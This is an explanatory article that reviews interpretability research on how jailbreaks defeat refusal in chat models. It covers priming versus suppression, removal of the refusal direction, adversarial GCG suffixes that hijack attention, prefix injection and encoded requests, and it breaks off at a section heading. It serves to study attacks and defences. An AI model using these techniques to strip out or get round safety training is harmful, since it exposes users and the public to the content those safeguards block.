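# How jailbreaks work: priming a harmful answer or suppressing refusal

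## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons and similar harms, and users have been finding ways around that training since ChatGPT came out. Some jailbreaks are long role-play scripts, others are strings of near-gibberish found by computer search, and the simplest is a few agreeable words placed at the start of the model's own answer.

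There are two competing explanations of why jailbreaks work. On the priming account, a jailbreak makes a compliant continuation likely enough to outweigh the model's refusal signal, which may be intact. On the suppression account, a jailbreak weakens the internal signal that produces refusal.

### How a chat model answers and refuses

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku). At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

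Chat models follow the same procedure. As Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains, all models of this kind, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens". A conversation reaches the model as one long text, in which chat template tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. In many models, the software adds the marker that opens the model's turn, which, according to the guide, signals that an answer comes next. The template tokens have no content of their own, but they are the last thing the model processes before it writes, and much of the decision to refuse seems to form there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the model's internal state at the last template token groups requests by whether the model goes on to refuse them.

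A model continues the text in its own turn as it would any other text. If someone else writes the first words of that turn, called a prefill, the model continues from them as if it had written them itself.

A base model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has had no safety training. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, on human preferences and on feedback from other AI systems. Part of that training rewards refusing harmful requests. How it changes the model internally is only partly known. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features, which are recurring patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning, for particular dangers such as software backdoors. These fed into more general features for harmful requests, which led to refusal. Feature sets that the team built from pretraining text alone contained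 very few refusal features. They hypothesise that the base model already has many separate concepts of harm, and that fine-tuning connects them to a common trigger. The trigger acts early. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals very often start with the word "I", so the team could study refusal as the choice of a single token. Other researchers use the term shallow alignment for the finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

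### Tools for looking inside

At each token position, the model carries a long vector called the residual stream through its layers, and every component adds its output to this vector. Components called MLPs process each position separately. Attention heads copy information to the current position only from earlier ones, so later text, such as a prefill, cannot change what the model has already computed over the prompt.

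Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors. To find a refusal direction, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream for each group at the template tokens, and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the difference to length one to get d, then ablated it by replacing every residual vector x with x − (x·d)d, so that the model could no longer represent anything along d. They also added the unscaled difference to the stream to see whether the model would refuse harmless requests. A refusal direction is defined as one that reduces refusal when removed and causes refusal when added. Speaking of a single refusal direction is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large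 Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. A harmfulness direction tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful, regardless of whether it refuses.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the model's activations. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained one on the residual stream at the last prompt token, and it distinguished harmful from benign requests almost perfectly in four small open models. But it gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests phrased like its training examples and only 0.49 to unsafe requests from another collection. Even a probe that works shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

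Activation patching tests whether the model uses particular activations to produce its output. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". In jailbreak research, the two prompts are usually a request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. Copying activations from the refusing run into the complying run shows which ones are enough to restore refusal. Copying in the opposite direction shows which ones refusal needs, and these may not be the same. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that backup components can take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, which makes the usual ones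 look less important than they are.

The last tool is attention knockout. Information passes between token positions only through attention, so a researcher can block attention from chosen positions to chosen earlier ones and see whether the behaviour still occurs. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced the method to study how models retrieve facts.

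### Where the debate began

The argument predates most of these measurements. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model can understand kinds of requests it never learned to refuse.

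Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building jailbreaks from it and then changing the part that was supposed to matter. In one attack, called prefix injection, the user tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. They reasoned that refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary text, so pretraining makes the model unlikely to refuse after it. On 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% with this attack, 6% when the phrase was only a greeting, and 3% with no attack. The difference between the attack and its altered version is about five prompts, which is modest evidence. Claude v1.3 refused every time. Another attack forbids the usual phrases of refusal. It succeeded with GPT-4 on 25% of the prompts, and on none when the rules were reversed to encourage apology.

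Their clearest case of mismatched generalisation was a request written in a text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of these requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the request. A gap in safety training for encoded requests only matters if the model can read the encoding.

Wei and colleagues' explanation of prefix injection is essentially the priming account. Their explanation of encoding attacks is closer to suppression, because an encoded request presumably never triggers the refusal signal that a plain request would. But they were describing causes in training, which do not correspond neatly to mechanisms at run time. Competing objectives could strengthen the tendency to comply, weaken refusal, or do both. They call the attack that forbids apologies "refusal suppression", but the name refers only to the wording of the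 output. They could not have looked for an internal signal in GPT-4 or Claude, because both were closed models, and they left to future work the question of whether the results of safety training "can be mechanistically interpreted". Their two causes are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists one at a time.

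### What each account commits to

In the priming account, the jailbreak adds something to the context that makes compliant text the likely continuation, even if the model's internal refusal signal is as strong as ever. In the suppression account, the jailbreak makes that signal weaker than it would be for the same request asked plainly, and the model complies because the signal is too weak to prevent it.

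A jailbreak could suppress refusal in two ways. The model may not recognise the harm, so nothing triggers a refusal. Or it may recognise the harm but still not refuse, because the link from judgement to refusal has failed. There is some evidence for both. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective jailbreaks lowered the perceived harmfulness of a prompt in most of the models tested, although a larger drop did not reliably mean a more effective attack. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that lower the refusal signal but leave the harm judgement intact. *HARC* (2026) found one attack that lowers refusal alone, another that lowers recognition of harm, and a third that lowers both.

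Lindsey and colleagues think different jailbreaks probably use different mechanisms. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and looks for a separate explanation of each successful prompt. A single attack can also both prime a harmful answer and suppress refusal. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied seven kinds of jailbreak on five models and report that components that favour agreement generally become more active, while those that favour refusal become less active.

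### Why behaviour cannot settle it

A made-up example shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose a model refuses with probability 1/(1+exp(c−r)), where r is a score for refusal and c is a score for compliance. For a plain harmful request, r = 6 and c = 2, so the model refuses 98% of the time. One jailbreak lowers r to 1, and another leaves r alone and raises c to 7. Both reduce the refusal rate to 27%, so the rate alone doesn't show which score changed.

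| Case | r | c | Chance of refusal | After adding 5 to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 2 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Jailbreak that suppresses refusal | 1 | 2 | 27% | 98% |
| Jailbreak that primes compliance | 6 | 7 | 27% | 98% |

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so the two jailbreaks have the same success rate, and we can't tell them apart by counting harmful answers. The same is true of a mixed attack that lowers r to 4 and raises c to 5.

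A natural experiment is to strengthen the refusal signal during a jailbreak and see whether the model refuses again. The last column shows that it does in both cases. Adding 5 to r reverses the change if the jailbreak lowered r, and outweighs the increase in c if the jailbreak raised c instead. Subtracting 5 from c would work equally well in both cases, so restoring refusal is very weak evidence about which one the jailbreak changed.

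In real experiments, refusal can also return for reasons unrelated to the signal that the researcher restored. Kwon took a model that a prefill had jailbroken and replaced its internal state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests. Refusal went back to 100%, but it also did so when the replacement was the average state for benign requests. The patch had disrupted the answer, and the model then defaulted to refusing.

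The two-score picture has counterparts in the literature. He and colleagues score each component by how much it raises a typical refusal token minus how much it raises a typical agreeing one. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one jailbreak as a competition between the model's drive to continue text and the defences it acquired in safety training. Measuring only the difference between the scores would leave the same ambiguity as in the table. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to measure r separately or use an intervention that changes one score but not the other.

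### Four tests that can

**Does the refusal signal fall before the answer starts?** The most direct test is to measure r, which is how far the residual stream at the template tokens points along the refusal direction, for both the plain request and the jailbroken one. Suppression predicts that r falls, for example from 6 to 1, while pure priming predicts no fall. Measuring the same activations along the harmfulness direction shows whether the model still represents the request as harmful.

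The reading has to be taken before the answer because the answer's words contaminate later readings. Kwon measured the model's state at the first position of the answer, along the direction that tracks harm, and got 2.80 without an attack and 0.22 under a compliant prefill. A prefill introducing an unrelated fun fact lowered the reading further, to −0.82, so much of the drop came from the words at that position rather than a loss of the harm signal.

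Because attention runs only backwards, a prefill cannot change anything the model computed over the prompt. The reading there is therefore guaranteed not to fall, which rules out suppression at the prompt but not during the answer. The test is more informative for attacks that change the user's message, such as adversarial suffixes, which are machine-optimised strings appended to the request. Even for these attacks, the size of the fall matters. In the mixed case above, r drops from 6 to 4, but with c still at 2 the model would refuse 88% of the time, so the drop would leave most of the jailbreak's effect unexplained.

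**Does blocking attention to the seeded opening stop the harmful answer?** If a jailbreak works because its compliant opening makes further compliance more likely, then blocking the answer's attention to that opening should remove the effect. If the jailbreak instead weakens refusal while the model reads the prompt, blocking attention during the answer comes too late to prevent the harmful answer.

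Blocking attention is a crude intervention, so the test needs a control. In each case, Kwon removed the same total amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt. Some tokens draw far more attention than the prefill does, so an arbitrary cut would not have been a fair comparison. The experiment can show what sustains a harmful answer but not what started it, because the model chooses its first new token from its state at the last token of the prefill, which the cut does not affect.

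The experiment also does not rule out one version of suppression. The seeded text might suppress refusal continuously, through the same attention that the experimenter cuts. Cutting that attention would then restore the refusal signal and stop the harmful answer, which is also what priming predicts.

**Does the same cut work in a base model?** A base model has had no safety training, so it has no trained refusal to suppress. If blocking its attention to the opening also reduces harmful content, then ordinary text continuation is enough to explain why the opening matters. If the cut works only in the chat model, that points to suppression. The measure here is harmful content, because a base model that loses the thread tends to ramble where a chat model would refuse. Kwon ran this comparison and found that the cut reduced harmful content in the base model too. Priming is therefore enough to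 explain the dependence on the opening, but the chat model may also have some suppression. Testing for that means measuring the difference between the two models, which is harder.

**Does the suffix add anything once a compliant opening is supplied?** GCG, the standard method for producing adversarial suffixes, searches for a string that makes the model begin its answer with agreement. On the simplest priming explanation, the suffix does nothing else, so it should be redundant when someone writes that opening for the model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested this with more than a thousand suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. Even with the opening supplied, many of the suffixes made the attack succeed more often than a meaningless filler string did, so those suffixes did more than produce the opening words.

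The test cannot show what that something is. The extra compliance could come from a weaker refusal signal or from a second push towards compliance that the opening alone did not give, and distinguishing them requires the reading at the template tokens. The test also works only if the prefill alone leaves enough requests refused for a suffix to make a difference. On the smallest model that Kwon studied, the prefill alone got compliance on 97 of 100 harmful requests, so even a suffix that switched refusal off completely could not have shown much of an effect.

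## Removing the refusal direction inside the model

If weakening the refusal signal is enough to jailbreak a model, removing the signal directly should make the model comply without any change to the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested this in 2024, and their experiment is still the clearest evidence that disabling refusal is enough. With the signal removed, the models answered plainly worded harmful requests without being given the start of an answer.

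### Finding the direction and taking it out

The team used 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from the 128 requests of each kind, then chose among them using another 32 of each. None of these requests appeared in the later tests.

Researchers call the method difference-in-means. With μ as the average over the harmful requests and ν as the average over the harmless ones, a candidate is

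m = μ − ν.

Each combination of layer and template token gives its own m, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidates. The team kept the one whose removal most reduced the model's tendency to open with a refusing word. Adding it also had to push the model towards refusing harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on them almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers because a direction that close to the output might represent only the "I" in "I cannot", and removing it could block that word without necessarily disabling refusal.

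Removing the direction replaces x with x − (x·d)d, where d is m scaled to length one. In two dimensions, with x = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), x·d is 2 and the edited vector is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along d. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and the edit removes only one. The team applied it at every layer and token position. When they added m instead, they did so only at the layer it came from.

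### What the edit did

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and 100 harmless requests. The team counted stock refusal phrases and had Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judge whether each answer was unsafe. The unedited models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Removing the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

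The edited models were otherwise close to normal, so general damage does not explain their harmful answers. Most scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with small losses in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse.

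In the made-up example with a refusal score r and a compliance score c, the edit corresponds to setting r to 0 and leaving c at 2, which cuts the chance of refusal from 98% to 12%. The edit relies on the tendency to comply that chat models already have because developers train them to be helpful. It shows only that a jailbreak doesn't have to strengthen that tendency.

Anyone who has a model's weights can make the edit permanent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that how well the edit works on a newer model depends on the particular release, not just its generation.

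### Caution that comes from an instruction

Arditi and colleagues also tested edited models on 159 requests from a second collection, HarmBench, and used its classifier to identify harmful answers. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before the conversation. With those prompts, the edit worked far better on Qwen than on Llama-2.

| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
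|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The percentages are attack success rates. Llama-2's default system prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's is short and has no such guidance. Arditi and colleagues speculate that the edit disables the model's own refusal mechanism but leaves its ability to follow instructions intact, so an edited Llama-2 still follows the safety instructions in its system prompt. Wei and colleagues had described instruction following as something that pulls a model away from safety, but in this case it would help keep the model safe.

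A later experiment supports part of this. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, computed directions from harmful and harmless requests in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and removed them while instructing the models to refuse. When the instruction was to refuse every request, removing the directions did little to stop the models refusing. Refusal on instruction apparently uses a different mechanism from the refusal that safety training produces.

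But when the instruction was only to decline harmful queries, removing a single direction still got the models to answer. This is a problem for the explanation of Llama-2, whose system prompt also asks for caution only about harm. One possible reason the instruction failed is that a model has to recognize harm to obey "refuse what is harmful", but not to obey "refuse everything", and the edit may have removed its ability to recognize harm. Llama-2's prompt may have helped so much because it shapes what the model writes throughout the answer, or because Llama-2 follows its system prompt unusually closely. Trying the same system prompt on all of these models would be an easy way to start finding out.

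Whatever the reason, the Llama-2 figures limit what researchers can conclude from the edit about refusal in general. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes a causal handle, which changes a behaviour when a researcher intervenes on it, from a complete bottleneck, which the behaviour can't occur without. The refusal direction is a causal handle, but it can't be a complete bottleneck for caution if a paragraph of instructions restores so much of that caution after the edit.

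### Harm or refusal?

The harmful requests in the training set differed from the harmless ones in at least two ways, because they were harmful and the model was about to refuse them. Subtracting the averages cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Researchers at Anthropic who traced refusals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that the directions in earlier work may represent harm in general rather than the assistant's refusal, although they add that Claude's safety training may simply be stronger than that of the models in those studies.

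The answer determines whether the edit stops the model from recognising harm or stops it from refusing despite recognising harm. The yoga reply fits the first reading fairly well, because the model described yoga as dangerous instead of merely declining. But models often cite danger when they refuse, so one reply is weak evidence.

For a finer view, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of seven categories of harm, they started from features close to the refusal direction and ranked them by their estimated effect on the first word of the answer. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and the team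 labelled these refusal features. They treated the features particular to some categories as harm features.

Suppressing the shared features disabled refusal much more effectively than suppressing the category-specific ones. But the category-specific features helped activate the shared ones. Suppressing the category-specific features reduced the shared features' activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a much larger random set. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) worked backwards from the refusal direction and found the same order. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature in the early layers represented sexual content.

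The evidence for the label "refusal features" is weaker than the evidence for the order. A feature that responds to harmful requests of every kind would also appear in all seven categories, and the Anthropic researchers found such features in Claude. Some of the shared features do seem to concern compliance and approval, but Yeo and colleagues distinguish general features from specific ones more convincingly than they distinguish refusal from harm.

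Part of the direction may also reflect how refusals are worded. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the direction in one small model broke down into features for hedging, politeness, apology and official language, plus one for the model's usual opening word, "As". The "As" feature was active in every refusal and also in 49% of wrong answers. The paper compared refusals with wrong answers, so the breakdown may not hold for refusals of dangerous requests.

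### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof because they had found a direction that works but hadn't shown that it was the only one or the best. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others. They used gradient descent rather than subtracting averages, adjusting a random vector until adding it caused refusal and removing it disabled refusal without affecting harmless answers.

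They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ, a refusal cone is every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with each λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

on condition that every direction in it controls refusal. With two vectors this is the quarter of the plane between them. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within Qwen 2.5, larger models supported larger cones. Quality fell as dimensions increased, and more of the directions that the team sampled from a cone did a poor job.

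Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, activity along a perpendicular one fell in later layers, because those layers compute from the edited activations. They therefore required that removing either direction not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer. They found several directions that met this condition, though each new one tended to control refusal less well than the previous ones. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, which suggests that they act on partly separate mechanisms.

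The team guided the search with example answers and refusals from models whose difference-in-means direction they had already removed or added. The search was therefore looking for other ways to reproduce the effects of those edits. It could succeed even by finding directions that the model hardly uses when it refuses on its own.

Work from 2026 mostly finds that refusal has many directions but that one is enough to control it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, tested the distinct directions they had computed for 11 categories, which include requests a model lacks the ability or the information to answer. Adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. What changed was the style of refusal, from moral disapproval to terse confusion. (At the highest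 strengths the models refused nearly everything, so some of the similarity is a ceiling effect.)

Removing a direction computed from a single category eliminated at most about 14% of refusals across the whole mixture in Gemma 2 9B, and at most 39% in Llama 3 8B. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together eliminated 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. This mixed direction is still a single vector, so the difference is not clear evidence that refusal depends on many mechanisms. Joad and colleagues also found that the category directions consist largely of the same sparse features in different proportions, with a shared core and a tail of features for particular styles and subjects. A direction from one narrow category may remove few refusals because it captures too little of the core.

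The newest direct test is from Wang and colleagues, in October 2026. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably turns it on and off, beyond which extra dimensions add little. They tried one, two, three and five. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, although directions from different methods often worked about equally well. For refusal in general contexts, even five were not enough. They tested only two small models, but Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, report that removing one direction sharply raised attack success in all four models they tried, so any other refusal features in those models did not compensate for the loss.

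Two findings complicate this without overturning it. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash and colleagues (2026) searched for minimal sets of features whose removal turns refusal into compliance. Joad and colleagues credit them with finding features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed, so refusal has some backup, though it is often too weak to keep the model refusing. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations vary across more dimensions when models mistakenly refuse harmless requests than when they refuse harmful ones, but the number of dimensions that control the behaviour may be different.

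The number of refusal directions matters when researchers test whether a jailbreak suppresses refusal. If they measure only the difference-in-means direction, they could miss a jailbreak that weakens refusal along another direction and wrongly count it as priming. Finding no fall along the difference-in-means direction is therefore weaker evidence for priming than it would be if refusal had only one direction.

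### Whether prompts do what the edit does

Removing the refusal direction shows that suppressing refusal is enough to make a model answer harmful requests, but not that jailbreak prompts suppress refusal. They could still work by priming a harmful answer. The edit is also more drastic, because it sets one component of the model's activations to exactly zero at every layer and token position, including those in the answer, whereas a user can change the activations only indirectly, by changing the text.

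Prompts can at least affect these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues ran the usual search for an adversarial suffix, but also had it weaken one of their independent refusal directions. The resulting suffixes weakened it substantially and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction internally. But the search also kept its usual goal of making the model open with agreement, so it is unclear how much of the 36% came from suppressing refusal and how much from priming a harmful answer.

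Ordinary jailbreaks also reduce the alignment between the model's activations and the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues saw this with one suffix on one small model, and Coalson and Hong measured it for six kinds of prompt attack. All six reduced the alignment in most cases, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong conclude that the attacks share a mechanism, which is plausible, but the reduction may accompany a jailbreak without causing it. They also measure alignment by the angle between the two vectors, averaged over layers. That angle can change because the activation has grown in other directions, even if its component along the refusal direction hasn't changed.

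Yeo and colleagues make a better comparison because they also looked at failed attacks. They took harmful requests disguised as innocent ones and had GPT-4o rewrite them to make the harm explicit again. They kept only the cases where the model being tested refused the explicit version. When the disguise had worked, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than for the explicit request. When it had failed, they were 18% and 10% less active. So the refusal signal falls more when an attack succeeds, and the fall doesn't just happen whenever a prompt gets longer or stranger.

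Even this evidence does not rule out priming. Yeo and colleagues selected features partly for their effect on the first word of a refusal, so these features may reflect a decision made earlier in the model's computation. If a prompt worked by priming a harmful answer, features that help produce "I cannot" could become less active as a result. To rule this out, researchers have to examine the earlier components that normally write to the refusal direction and find out why they stop.

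## Optimised suffixes that redirect attention

Adversarial suffixes are a useful test of the two accounts because GCG, the search method that produces most of them, aims for an answer that opens with agreement, which is a priming goal. Researchers who have examined models' internals during these attacks find that the refusal signal drops, even though a suffix optimised for priming might be expected to make compliance more likely without affecting that signal.

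This is less of a contradiction than it seems. In the made-up formula from earlier, lowering the refusal score r has the same effect as raising the compliance score c, and a search that checks only the model's first words will accept either. So we can't tell from the search's goal which score the finished suffix changes.

### One suffix and eight attention heads

Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model refuses, each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random string was a control, since any extra text after a request might weaken refusal a little. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

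At the last token before the answer, the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction was high for plain harmful requests and stayed high with random strings added. With the suffix, the similarity fell to roughly the level of harmless requests. The model had not yet written anything, so the words of the answer can't have caused the fall.

To find the components responsible, they measured each component's direct contribution to refusal, which is the part of its output that lies along the refusal direction. They then picked the eight attention heads with the largest contributions on plain harmful requests. Adding the suffix sharply reduced those contributions, and random strings had no comparable effect.

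This seems to happen because the suffix changes where the heads attend. Each head's output is a weighted mix of what it copies from earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. These eight heads normally concentrate their weight on the request, which contains the harmful content. With the suffix, they shifted weight from the request to the suffix.

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so any weight the suffix gains comes from other tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the request and therefore writes 7 units of refusal signal. If a suffix cuts that weight to 0.2 and adds nothing along the refusal direction itself, the head writes only 2 units, even though the request's tokens still carry the same information.

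This is a plausible full account of how the suffix suppresses refusal, but Arditi and colleagues' evidence for it is only observational. They didn't restore the original attention to see whether refusal returned, and they list their use of a single model and a single suffix among the study's limitations.

### Does a bigger fall make a better suffix?

A single suffix could easily be unrepresentative. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 suffixes for each of four chat models, with 100 suffixes made for each of 100 harmful requests. They tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human judgments 98.65% of the time.

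For each pair, they measured three quantities at the end of the instruction. Let a be the activation for the request alone, a′ the activation with the suffix added, and v the refusal direction.

- Refusal connectivity is a·v, which measures how strongly the request triggers the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is a·v − a′·v, the amount by which the suffix lowers that reading.
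- Orthogonal shift is the length of whatever part of the change a′ − a is perpendicular to v.

Unlike an angle, the push changes only if the component along v changes, which makes it a better measure of suppression.

The team then fitted a logistic regression that uses all three quantities to predict whether a suffix will jailbreak a request. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity increases by one standard deviation.

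| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

All of these are statistically significant except the −0.18. In Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21 when the other quantities are at their averages. In Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 3. The measured quantities together explain 19% of the variation in Llama 3.2 and 69% in Qwen.

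Suffixes that lower the refusal signal further tend to work on more requests, as we would expect if they suppress refusal. If they worked mainly by priming, we might expect the orthogonal shift to matter most, because a suffix could move the model towards agreement without moving it along the refusal direction. The orthogonal shift matters much less than the push, and in two of the models its coefficient is negative. But it measures only the size of a movement, so this regression would miss a small movement in exactly the right direction, which could make compliance much more likely.

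Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix made for one request transfers slightly better to requests with a similar meaning, but similarity explains less than 5% of the variation in transfer in every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for and succeeded on others, which suggests that they act on something many requests have in common. They might suppress a shared refusal mechanism, or they might make the model more inclined to agree in general.

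### Cutting the suffix off from the template tokens

All of this is correlation. Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened on the attention itself, using 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B.

A suffix can influence the answer by two routes. The chat template tokens, which come between the user's text and the model's answer, can attend to the suffix and pass information from it to the answer. The answer tokens can also attend to the suffix directly. When the team used attention knockout to block the flow from the suffix to the template tokens, nearly all the attacks failed, even though the answer tokens could still attend to the suffix.

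This result is also consistent with the priming account. The first word of the model's answer is determined at the last template token, so a suffix that only primed an agreeable first word would also have to act there. The team therefore repeated the knockout with an agreeing opening already written into the model's turn. If the suffix only produced that opening, the knockout should now have made no difference, but most of the attacks still failed.

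That is strong evidence against the simplest priming explanation, because whatever the template tokens take from the suffix still matters after the answer has begun with agreement. The result also fits the team's finding that many suffixes work better than a meaningless filler string even when someone supplies the opening of the answer.

The knockout may bring refusal back simply by damaging the model, since damage was enough to do so in Kwon's patching experiment. Ben-Tov and colleagues partly address this concern by also running the experiment in the other direction. They used activation patching to carry the effect of successful attacks over to failed ones, and this made failed attacks succeed. Damage is unlikely to turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

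Neither experiment separates r from c, because the template tokens could pass on either kind of influence. The case for suppression depends on combining these interventions with measurements of the refusal direction, most of which were made on other models.

### Measuring the hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues call the suffix's takeover of the template tokens "hijacking". They measure it with a dominance score, which reflects how much the suffix actually contributes to those tokens. Attention weights alone would be a poor measure, because a head can put a large weight on a token and copy very little from it.

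At a given layer, attention adds a vector y to the residual stream of a template token. This vector is a sum of contributions, y = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ, with one term for each token the template token can attend to. Each term combines the heads' attention weights on that token with the information they copy from it. Dominance is the extent to which the total comes from a particular stretch of text, such as the suffix. Written as a share of the total, for a stretch S, it is

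D(S) = (y_S · y) / (y · y),

where y_S is the sum of the contributions from the tokens in S.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (1, 0). The total, y, is (4, 3), so y · y is 25. The suffix's share is (12 + 9)/25, or 0.84, and the request's is 4/25, or 0.16. The shares always add up to 1, but one can exceed 1 if the rest of the text has a negative share.

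GCG suffixes dominate the template tokens unusually strongly. Suffixes vary widely in how many harmful requests they work on, and the more dominant ones tend to work on more. The rank correlation between dominance and the number of requests a suffix works on is 0.55 at layer 20 of the model's 26.

That is a moderate correlation. Its square is 0.30, so differences in dominance account for about 30% of the variance in rank. A looser fit is to be expected, because the score measures how much the template tokens receive from the suffix but not what they receive. Two suffixes could crowd out the request equally well and still differ in what they replace it with.

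*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) connects the attention to the refusal direction. An attention sink is a token that draws a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens, as punctuation and template tokens often do. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. Across several models and kinds of suffix attack, weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it increased attack success. The sinks also cause changes along the refusal direction that build up from layer to layer and suppress the refusal signal.

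If this is right, a suffix may suppress refusal in two ways at once. It draws attention away from the request, so the heads that normally write the refusal signal receive less information from it, and it also adds something that works against refusal. Returning attention to the request would fix the first problem but might leave some of the second in place.

### How much attention the request loses

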